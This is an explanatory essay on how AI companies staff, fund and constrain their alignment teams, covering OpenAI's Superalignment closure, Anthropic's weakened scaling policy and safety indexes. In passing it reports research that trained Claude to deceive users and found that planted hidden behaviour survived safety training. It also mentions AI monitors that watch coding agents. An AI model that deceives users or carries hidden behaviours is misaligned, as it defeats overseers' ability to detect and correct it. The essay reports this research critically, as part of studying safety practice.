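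David Robinson left OpenAI around the start of October after three and a half years, during which he led the writing of the safety reports that accompany its major models. In an essay for The Atlantic, he criticized the company's culture. OpenAI releases products, sees what goes wrong and fixes it, a method it calls iterative deployment. As quoted in CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează*, Robinson argues that this guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures get bigger as the systems get more capable. He wants frontier developers to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, where one tired mechanic can't cause a disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he told an interviewer that trial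 and error had worked well enough for chatbots.

Robinson also explained why he hadn't stayed to push for change. According to Playtech.ro's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, he could have sought changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were so busy with the next release that they had almost no time for anything larger. He concluded that pressure has to come partly from outside. This is a problem for the usual defence of working inside, which assumes that a worried employee will use their position to change the company. Even an employee with access to executives, complete freedom to speak and excellent intentions may spend every week finishing the report on the current model.

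He had sounded less certain a few weeks earlier when, according to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*, he wrote that OpenAI was changing by the day but that he didn't know whether it was changing fast enough. Some people have accused those who resigned publicly of running a coordinated campaign, which those involved deny. Robinson hired a public relations firm but says the decision to speak was entirely his own. OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or withholds models when necessary. It also promised better monitoring and more work with outside assessors, but it had already committed to embedded evaluators in September, before Robinson left.

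Robinson's departure probably hurt OpenAI more than Chughtai's hurt Google, because Robinson knew how the company turned test results into public reports and could describe the process to outsiders. It also removed a worried person from that process. If his successor is less worried, OpenAI's next safety reports may reassure readers more than they should.

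## What companies gain from having an alignment team

A safety report that reassures people is useful to a company whether or not it is accurate. Critics call misleading reassurance safetywashing. The forum post *Safetywashing*, which proposed the word in 2022, begins with a two-acre butterfly preserve that Chevron keeps in southern California. Chevron reportedly spends little on the butterflies and many millions of dollars on television advertisements about them. The post's AI example is a start-up that trained models to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence", apparently because the work involves gathering feedback about what people want. Nearly any AI company gathers such feedback and could make the same claim. One commenter remembered often hearing the word in 2018 from people who worked on AI ethics.

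*Beware safety-washing*, a post from January 2023, applies the idea to teams. One trick it lists is to start or expand a safety team and feature it in the media, but give it little power. The post predicted that such tricks would mislead people into working for or funding harmful companies, create a false sense of security, and weaken companies' incentive to make their products safer, because the companies would already have the public's approval.

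### Greenwashing and tobacco research

Safetywashing is harder to expose than greenwashing. Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars as clean until researchers measured some of the cars' emissions on the road and found far more nitrogen oxides than US law allowed. Nobody, including a company's own executives, can measure the chance that a future model escapes human control, so a company may even safetywash without realising it.

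In January 1954, weeks after hiring a public relations firm to respond to reports linking smoking to lung cancer, cigarette makers published a statement in hundreds of US newspapers promising to fund research on smoking and health. The committee they set up, and its successor, gave scientists hundreds of millions of dollars over four decades. Much of the money went to research on other possible causes of disease, such as heredity, and the companies cited the continuing research as proof that the question of whether smoking caused disease was still open. In 2006 a US federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public.

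The cigarette makers cast doubt on a danger that independent scientists had already found, whereas Anthropic's alignment staff publish evidence of danger in Anthropic's own models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes Hubinger's 2023 plan to train a version of Claude to deceive its users and test whether standard methods would remove the deception. In January 2024, he and his colleagues reported that safety training had failed to remove hidden behaviour they had planted in models.

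The comparison is more accurate for the choice of research questions. Whoever pays for most of the research in a small field influences what the field studies. A developer has good commercial reasons to study how to make its next model safe, but hardly any to study whether anyone should build the model after it.

### Staff, customers and products

Some talented researchers won't work for a company they consider reckless. An alignment team gives them a reason to join, even if they then work on pre-training, as Coxon did. Anthropic listed a culture "where frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing" among its core advantages in a September draft of its prospectus, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The venture capital firm SignalFire, which tracks technology workers' careers, reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were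 eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. The figure doesn't show how much of that difference is due to Anthropic's reputation for safety rather than its pay, its products or the prospects for its shares. The advantage may also be shrinking. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

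Amodei claims that safety attracts customers. He told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 for Anthropic in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 the year before, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. But they may have chosen Claude for the code it writes rather than for its safety. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's standards. He mainly blames a period when Claude models were relatively weak in practice while OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

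Anthropic also seems to think that customers pay for new models. In its draft IPO filing, it told investors that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that a company must release them in steady, overlapping succession to stay at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). A reputation for safety probably helps most when a customer is choosing between models of similar quality.

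Alignment work also saves money by preventing faults. Anthropic warns in the filing that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after release, and might then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. It also warns that a serious accident with any company's model could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). So Anthropic has a commercial reason to give safety research to its rivals, although this looks purely generous.

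These incentives are real but far too small for the danger of human extinction. A company can lose no more than it is worth. Anthropic ended its first day of trading at $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). If a life is worth only $1 million, human extinction would cost $8,000 trillion, about 4,600 times as much. Commercial self-interest can explain why a company stops its agents from deleting customers' files, but it would justify spending only a tiny fraction of what preventing extinction is worth.

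### Investors

In its early years, Anthropic raised money from people who feared AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on extinction risk, led its $124 million funding round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire with similar concerns, led the next one, for $580 million. Without a reputation for safety, the company would have had trouble raising money from them.

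Later investors seem to have cared much less. SaferAI, which grades developers on how they manage risk, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, moving it from "moderate" to "weak", and cut it again to 1.7 a year later, according to itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion the following May, and that between those dates the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. The post doesn't claim that the rising valuation caused the change of policy, but weaker commitments evidently didn't frighten investors away.

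Anthropic's draft prospectus describes safety as an advantage, a cost and a threat to profits. The company wrote that building reliable and trustworthy AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". Wang and Soni report that it also called safety work "resource-intensive", said the work competes with computing power and salaries for limited funds, and admitted that the returns were unclear. It warned that its governance could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests".

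Part of that governance is Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, which the company describes on the filing's cover as consistent with its commitment to safety. The law requires such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted this could lead some investors to discount the stock. Any such discount was hard to see on the first day of trading. The obligation is also weaker than it sounds, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue to enforce it, so other people the company affects cannot.

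Investors may come to see spending on growth as spending on safety. Anthropic's founders present the share sale as a step towards reducing AI's dangers, and argue that more powerful AI is needed to make AI safe. *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, in The Business Times, describes this as a paradox in the pitch. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking people to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

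### Regulators and rivals

A company's safety staff can brief officials, and the policies they write can become templates for legislation. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as the leading ones already did. A law like that requires them to change little and may head off a stricter one. Michael Hiltzik, a columnist at the L.A. Times, thinks the regulation that big AI companies have proposed amounts to self-regulation.

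Companies' actions on particular laws are more informative than their general statements. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to require licences for the most capable models. The next month, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued over disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and Amodei attacked the idea in the New York Times, as Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* mentions.

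| Company | SB 1047 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Had asked the White House for relief from state laws |
| Google | Opposed it | Lobbied for it, the Financial Times reported |
| Meta | Opposed it | Lobbied for it, the Financial Times reported |

Anthropic has the best record of the four on these two measures. But one of the changes it successfully requested removed the state's power to sue a developer for poor safety practices before a disaster had happened. This was an odd request for Anthropic to make, because the state can't sue afterward if the disaster is human extinction.

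The companies and their leaders also spend money on elections. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own funds, while Google relied more on conventional lobbying. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

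Critics accuse Amodei of wanting to shape AI to his liking and shut out competitors. Regulation can shut out smaller companies. If complying with a law cost every developer $50 million a year, it would take 0.14% of Anthropic's $35 billion in annual revenue but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $100 million. Altman's proposed licences might have had this effect. SB 1047 mostly wouldn't have, because it exempted cheaper models. Large developers, which would have benefited from a barrier to newcomers, opposed the bill, while Musk, whose xAI was then trying to catch up, supported it.

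The charge better fits Amodei's support for restricting chip exports to China, since the restrictions hold back Chinese competitors. But he could also sincerely want them. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they disapproved of drinking and the bootleggers because the legal shops would be closed. A company can support a law for both moral and commercial reasons.

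Anthropic's positions have also done it some harm, and a company that wanted only to please its regulators would have chosen different ones. Anthropic warns investors that its stands on safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and unfavourable treatment in government contracts and visa decisions, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. In February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. In June the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of them, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer until the department relented, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

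### Warnings as advertising

Talk of extinction can help promote a product by implying that it is immensely powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, saying that people might use it to mass-produce deceptive text. The decision got a lot of publicity. Nine months later OpenAI released the full model, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Hiltzik makes the related accusation that apocalyptic fears distract people from the harm AI does now, as its promoters hope they will.

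A company benefits more from warning about AI's dangers if it also offers protection from them, because customers who believe AI is dangerous have a reason to buy it from the most careful supplier. *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about* (Eadicicco and Goldman, 2026) sums up Anthropic's message to its customers as "We're the good guys."

The usual reply is that the warnings are older than the companies. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called an ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. This history shows that AI companies did not make up the danger to sell their products, though they may still exploit it.

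Warning of extinction is also a strange and risky way to win customers. Wang and Soni found few if any other public companies that had suggested their own technology could wipe out humanity. The State of AI points out that a frank prospectus would give plaintiffs' lawyers, short sellers and hostile senators a written admission that the product may be catastrophically dangerous. A company could win goodwill with less risk by funding scholarships, or research on bias and children's safety, without saying that its technology might kill people.

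Anthropic's prospectus is a partial test of the charge that the company's warnings about AI are marketing. If warnings helped sell shares, Anthropic should have stressed them most when it was asking for tens of billions of dollars. In Mowshowitz's reading, it instead played the danger down and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible, though cautious lawyers may explain some of this. Anthropic was much less restrained about its good intentions. By Hiltzik's count, the prospectus uses the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times. Before ringing the Nasdaq's opening bell, Amodei spoke of an "obsession with safety" that went back to the company's beginnings, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Marketing therefore explains Anthropic's statements about its good intentions better than it explains its warnings about AI.

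### What a costly act can show

None of these benefits proves that a company funds alignment research in order to get them. A clean kitchen attracts customers to a restaurant, but the owner may also want to keep them from getting sick. A sincere company and a cynical one would both benefit, so an outsider can't use the benefits to tell which kind a company is.

A costly signal can. This is an act that a company merely seeking a good reputation would be unlikely to perform, because it costs too much. Let s be the probability that a sincere company performs some act, and r the probability that a company interested only in its reputation does. An observer who starts out giving the company a probability p of being sincere should, after seeing the act, raise or lower it to

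ps / (ps + (1 − p)r).

Suppose the probability that a company is sincere, p, is 50%. Nearly every AI company with a safety team publishes safety papers, so the probability of publishing might be 0.9 for a sincere company (s) and 0.8 for an insincere one (r). Publication then raises the probability of sincerity only to 53%. If a sincere company has a 0.5 probability of doing something more expensive and an insincere one has a 0.1 probability, seeing a company do it raises the probability of sincerity to 83%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Fifty papers also aren't fifty independent pieces of evidence, because they may all result from one decision to run a research group that publishes.

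With the same numbers, the probability that a company is sincere falls from 50% to 36% if it doesn't perform the expensive act. This is a smaller change than the rise to 83% if it does, because half of all sincere companies wouldn't perform it either. Two people who start with different estimates can both learn from the act and still disagree. A critic who gives Anthropic a 10% chance of being sincere should go up to 36% after seeing the act, and an admirer who starts at 90% should go up to 98%.

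In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude or lose a $200 million contract and be blacklisted. Anthropic refused, and the Defense Department designated it a supply chain risk. The contract was worth only about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but the blacklisting put much more revenue at risk, and a company that cared only about its image could probably have found a compromise. The refusal is decent evidence that Anthropic will lose money over a principle. It is weaker evidence about alignment, because the dispute was about how people may use Claude. Anthropic also loosened its core safety policy the same week.

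An act that seems likely to hurt a company may end up helping it. Eadicicco and Goldman recall that Apple refused to help investigators get into a murderer's iPhone after the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. Many people condemned the company, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, but privacy later became central to its brand. A patient company might foresee a similar benefit and refuse for the sake of its reputation. If that increased r from 0.1 to 0.3, the act would raise an even prior only to about 63%. How strongly the act counts as evidence depends on the harm the company expected when it decided, not on how things turned out.

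On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. A better test of that commitment is whether the company delays a model that customers are waiting to pay for, because keeping it would then cost revenue.

The formula also compares two pure types of company, but real companies have mixed motives. Anthropic's researchers may want to prevent extinction while its sales staff want a reliable product and its shareholders want a good return, and all of them can support the same alignment team. Their interests diverge when the work stops being profitable. A company can improve its reputation with research that outsiders admire and its sales by fixing faults that customers notice, but neither goal gives it much reason to fund an expensive investigation that might show it shouldn't build its next model.

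## What companies promised their safety teams and what the teams received

A company's motives for funding an alignment team are hard to see, but some of what it gives the team can be counted. Alignment researchers need colleagues, computing power, and access to a model early enough to study it properly. They also need standing, which depends on how senior their leader is, how much formal say they have over releases, and whether the team will still exist in two years. Companies publish very little about any of this. The best-documented case began with an unusually specific promise.

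### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI gave a new team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

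People often remember this as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, but the promise was smaller. It covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, when AI companies were buying processors as fast as they could get them. Let C be that amount, and suppose OpenAI used k times as much over the four years. The promised share of the total would be

0.2C / kC = 0.2 / k.

If OpenAI's computing power grew to five times what it had secured when it made the promise, the promised share would be 4% of the total. If it grew to 20 times, the share would be 1%, and OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while using the other 99% for other things. The promise also covered work on the problem outside the team, since OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute". Even so, this was a lot of computing power to promise for research with no product.

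The team did get results. In December 2023 it tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, as people would have to do with superintelligence. It trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and the resulting model performed roughly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. GPT-4 had partly learned the intended tasks instead of just copying its supervisor's mistakes.

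By then the team had lost Sutskever, its most powerful protector. In November OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Altman. Within a week Altman had returned and Sutskever had lost his board seat. Goldman (2024) writes that Sutskever then seemed to disappear.

The following May, half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never allocated it the promised computing power. They said the team got far less through the ordinary budget, and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Nobody had settled whether the 20% would arrive evenly or mostly in the fourth year, so OpenAI could have claimed that it still had three years to deliver. Leike publicly said something similar when he resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI published no figures to contradict these accounts.

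Sutskever and Leike announced their departures within hours of each other, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into its four-year plan, merging it into the company's broader research. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work and left in August for Anthropic, a competitor. A later article in Fortune (2024) names seven other researchers who had left by then, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Collin Burns. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of AGI and that about 16 remained. Leike and Kirchner also joined Anthropic, and Superalignment's plan continued there when Kirchner helped build the automated alignment researchers that the company described in August 2026.

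### Two more closures

In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, disclosed the closure as he resigned. He wrote that OpenAI, other frontier developers and the world were all unprepared. OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams.

OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI transferred the team's seven employees and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist". This was less bad for alignment research than the team's name suggests, because OpenAI had set it up in 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. However, some coverage, such as Panda's *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*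 (2026), describes the team's job in terms of the company's models.

OpenAI has closed one alignment team, not three. The other two groups it closed were small and asked broader questions about what the company was doing. Losing them may still matter. A technical team can find out whether a model deceives its users, but nobody on such a team has the job of asking whether the company is ready for the model after next.

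OpenAI described its current safety teams in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety. Johannes Heidecke leads Safety Systems and Mia Glaese leads Alignment. Their groups work on areas including interpretability, dangerous capabilities, oversight, scheming and automated alignment research.

### Whether the work survived

OpenAI's usual explanation for closing a team is that its work continues elsewhere in the company. Alignment researchers who work alongside the people training a model may have more influence on it than a separate department would. If the team's work did continue, experienced staff should have stayed, its research should have kept being published, and someone should have taken over its authority.

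During 2024 OpenAI lost both of Superalignment's leaders, then their successor, and, by Kokotajlo's estimate, nearly half of the people doing related work. It has evidently hired others since, but nobody outside the company knows how many. The survey included a question for each company about the approximate number of technical staff on its safety teams, and OpenAI named its teams without giving a number.

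The record on publications is better. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a site that tracked developers' safety practices, counted papers and other substantial outputs that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misalignment or misuse. He left out work on capabilities, hallucinations and ordinary model documentation. His list runs to July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute extended it to the end of May 2026.

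| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People who were leaving or had left OpenAI must have written some of its 2024 papers, but its nine papers in 2025 and five in the first five months of 2026 suggest that its researchers kept publishing at a fairly steady rate. Anthropic published more than twice as many in 2025 with roughly half the staff. These counts weight minor and major papers equally, and different people did the counting before and after July 2025, so small differences mean little. The counts also exclude unpublished research.

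The Superalignment team never had a veto over releases, so it had little authority to pass on. OpenAI has arguably given safety more formal power since. Days after the team's closure became public, OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee of board members, which later gained the power to delay a release. OpenAI also has an internal Safety Advisory Group, but executives can override its advice, and the institute wants OpenAI to end that power.

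OpenAI also uses computing power for a kind of safety work that didn't exist in 2023. One of its best reasoning models, at the highest effort setting, reads the full record of what its internal coding agents do and alerts staff to suspicious actions. This must be expensive, and it protects OpenAI's own systems as well as the public.

The explanation therefore holds up reasonably well for research output but poorly for the people who were doing the work. It can't be tested for the 20% of compute that OpenAI promised, because once the company dissolved the team, nobody was left whose job was to ask for it.

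### Staff and money at the other developers

No frontier developer publishes audited figures for the staff, computing power or money it devotes to alignment. Five companies answered the institute's 2026 survey, but only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number of safety staff, reporting "10+" people working on immediate product safety. Anthropic and Meta named teams, and Google DeepMind's published answers don't address the question. xAI didn't return the survey, for the first time since the index began.

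Anthropic lists separate teams for alignment science, interpretability, safeguards, and red-teaming, in which staff attack a model to find its weaknesses. In August 2026 it said about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. That was nearly 3% of the 5,300 people it employed in September. Those engineers would otherwise have been building things to sell, but customers will pay for security, reliability and privacy too, and none of the three is alignment research. Security does matter for catastrophic risk, because a thief who copied a model's weights could remove its safeguards.

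Anthropic's $1 billion, five-year contract with Accenture for embedded evaluators is one of the few sums anyone has disclosed. It comes to about $50 million a quarter, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $16.8 billion according to Mowshowitz in *AI #190*. The contract is only one item, so this percentage doesn't measure the company's total spending on safety. Grants to outsiders are smaller. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research that the UK's AI Security Institute created, and a Google DeepMind fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year.

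Google DeepMind has the steadiest record of the group, and its 40 papers since 2023 are second only to Anthropic's 46. In December 2025 its interpretability researchers announced that they would stop trying to fully reverse-engineer a network and work instead on narrower tasks where they could measure progress. The team's standing is less clear, because reviewers for the index couldn't tell which body inside the company, if any, can halt a deployment without executives' agreement.

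Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI products, giving the same sort of assurance that OpenAI had. The team had worked mainly on problems such as unfair treatment of different groups of users. Meta has since formed a team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment inside its superintelligence division, and the institute's reviewers noted that the company had started to engage with the risks of frontier AI.

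The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no qualifying papers in three and a half years. OpenAI has had far worse publicity for closing safety teams than xAI has had for apparently never building one. OpenAI is partly responsible for this because it made a promise that people could check, but the difference in publicity also gives other companies a reason to promise nothing.

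### Anthropic's promise to pause

A safety team has more standing if company policy obliges executives to act on the team's findings. Anthropic made the first important attempt at such a policy in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set required safeguards for each. It committed to pause training whenever it could build more capable models but could not yet meet the requirements for them. An alignment researcher could then cite an unmet requirement as grounds for a pause the company had already agreed to.

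Anthropic said from the start that it might loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened this exception considerably, saying it might lower its own safeguards if any other developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, though it would say so publicly and press the US government to regulate. Even so, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

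Anthropic gave up that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update so far. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment as needed only while it believes it has a significant lead. Amodei estimates that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Under this rule, Anthropic would not have to delay if it were level with its rivals, and would probably have to delay for about three months if it were three months ahead.

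Anthropic says it made the change because the danger depends on what several developers do, so strict measures by one of them might achieve little or even backfire. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic (2026) also presents the new version as a way to be more transparent and accountable about its decisions.

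Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic simply broke its word, and that some now consider developers' safety commitments worthless. Many expect the company to keep making some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

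Anthropic's argument about risk is respectable, but it applied equally in September 2023, when OpenAI was ahead and plainly wasn't going to wait. Anthropic could reply that it still hoped then that rivals or governments would adopt the same rule. That would have been a good reason to make the promise conditional on their doing so, but the original version made an exception only for an extreme emergency. People took jobs at Anthropic, invested in it and defended it in public partly because of that promise, which the company loosened and then withdrew as its models became more powerful.

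Disclosure has mostly replaced the pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends safeguards for the whole industry and commits the company to a published roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with provision for outside review. Some of the policy's strictest ideas, such as enforcing usage rules against all employees, including the chief executive, are only recommendations to the industry.

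The roadmap's early goals were soft. In April, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of them by launching its planned "moonshot R&D projects" and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, but Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

Later that month, Anthropic strengthened the outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now ask for an external review of a risk report, must approve the reviewers, and gets regular briefings. This is an improvement, because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick lenient ones. But even if the trustees and the public learn from a report that a model is dangerous, the report doesn't oblige Anthropic to hold the model back. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect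 in July, still has a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors.

### Exceptions for what competitors do

Other developers have moved in the same direction. The institute compared their earlier promises with the policies in force at the beginning of June 2026:

| Company | Earlier promise | Policy in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause whenever safeguards fall behind | Delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
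| OpenAI | Deploy only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | Halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards; may adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Put development or deployment on hold if safeguards aren't ready | No commitment to pause |
| Meta | Stop development at the critical threshold | Continue development with mitigations |

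OpenAI introduced its exception in April 2025 with conditions. Before using it, the company would have to confirm that the level of risk in the world had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

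Google DeepMind weakened its commitment to pause with each version of its Frontier Safety Framework. In the first version, it wrote that it "would" put development or deployment on hold. In the second, it wrote that its response "may" involve doing so, and that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The third version omits the commitment. OpenAI's policy is stronger on paper because it still contains a promise, though with an exception.

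Each exception is defensible by itself. If a rival has already released a dangerous system, withholding a similar one prevents less harm. The exceptions become a problem when every developer has one. Suppose four companies each promise to stay slightly more careful than the least careful of the others. If one drops its safeguards, the other three may weaken theirs almost as much without breaking a promise. Reviewers for the index made the same complaint about all the developers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that voluntary rules are eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

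### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index is the broadest attempt to compare developers. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents, press reports and the survey, and covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across the six areas.

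Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, short of the 2.7 needed for a B−. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. Meta got a D+, and xAI failed with 0.65.

For alignment teams, the overall grades matter less than the grades for existential safety, which covers companies' strategies for controlling very capable AI, their monitoring of models in internal use, their technical safety research and their support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ in this area, Google DeepMind got a D, and every other company got an F. Anthropic's overall lead owes a good deal to a B+ for sharing information and a B for governance. Among the nine companies, the institute found no public safety plan that put a number on the chance of losing control. Several reviewers doubted the companies' safety research, and one objected to interpretability as a main strategy because "detection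 is not prevention".

The institute behind the index can't verify what companies tell it, and it admits that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. The index's evidence also predates the attack on Hugging Face and the companies' promises to accept embedded evaluators.

The institute isn't neutral either. It campaigns against building superintelligence, and on two of its indicators it gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing its own 2025 statement. But if reviewers weighted the indicators equally, those two would make up about 3% of the total, far too little to explain why the industry's best score is a C+.

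Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing figures. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it is allowing "at least some form of" embedded evaluators. An evaluator with an employee's access could look up how many processor-hours went to alignment experiments each month and whether their share of the total was rising. Headcounts would be harder to trust, because a company could greatly increase its reported alignment staff by counting everyone who works on post-training.

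## Whether safety findings have delayed or stopped models

A well-staffed safety team achieves little if nobody acts on what it finds. Someone has to report a worrying result, someone with authority has to take it seriously, and the company has to accept the time and money lost by acting on it.

According to a Bloomberg account relayed in Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The company was about to release the model, its rivals were preparing their own, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He postponed the release, a decision he called painful, and ordered more tests. After nearly a week, the testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

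The warning reached Amodei, who could act on it, and he did so before he knew whether it was right. But the delay was short and the danger was misuse, so the case doesn't show what he would have done about a problem that took six months to resolve, or about a finding on the model's own aims, which are much harder to test than its knowledge of biology.

### Who makes the decision

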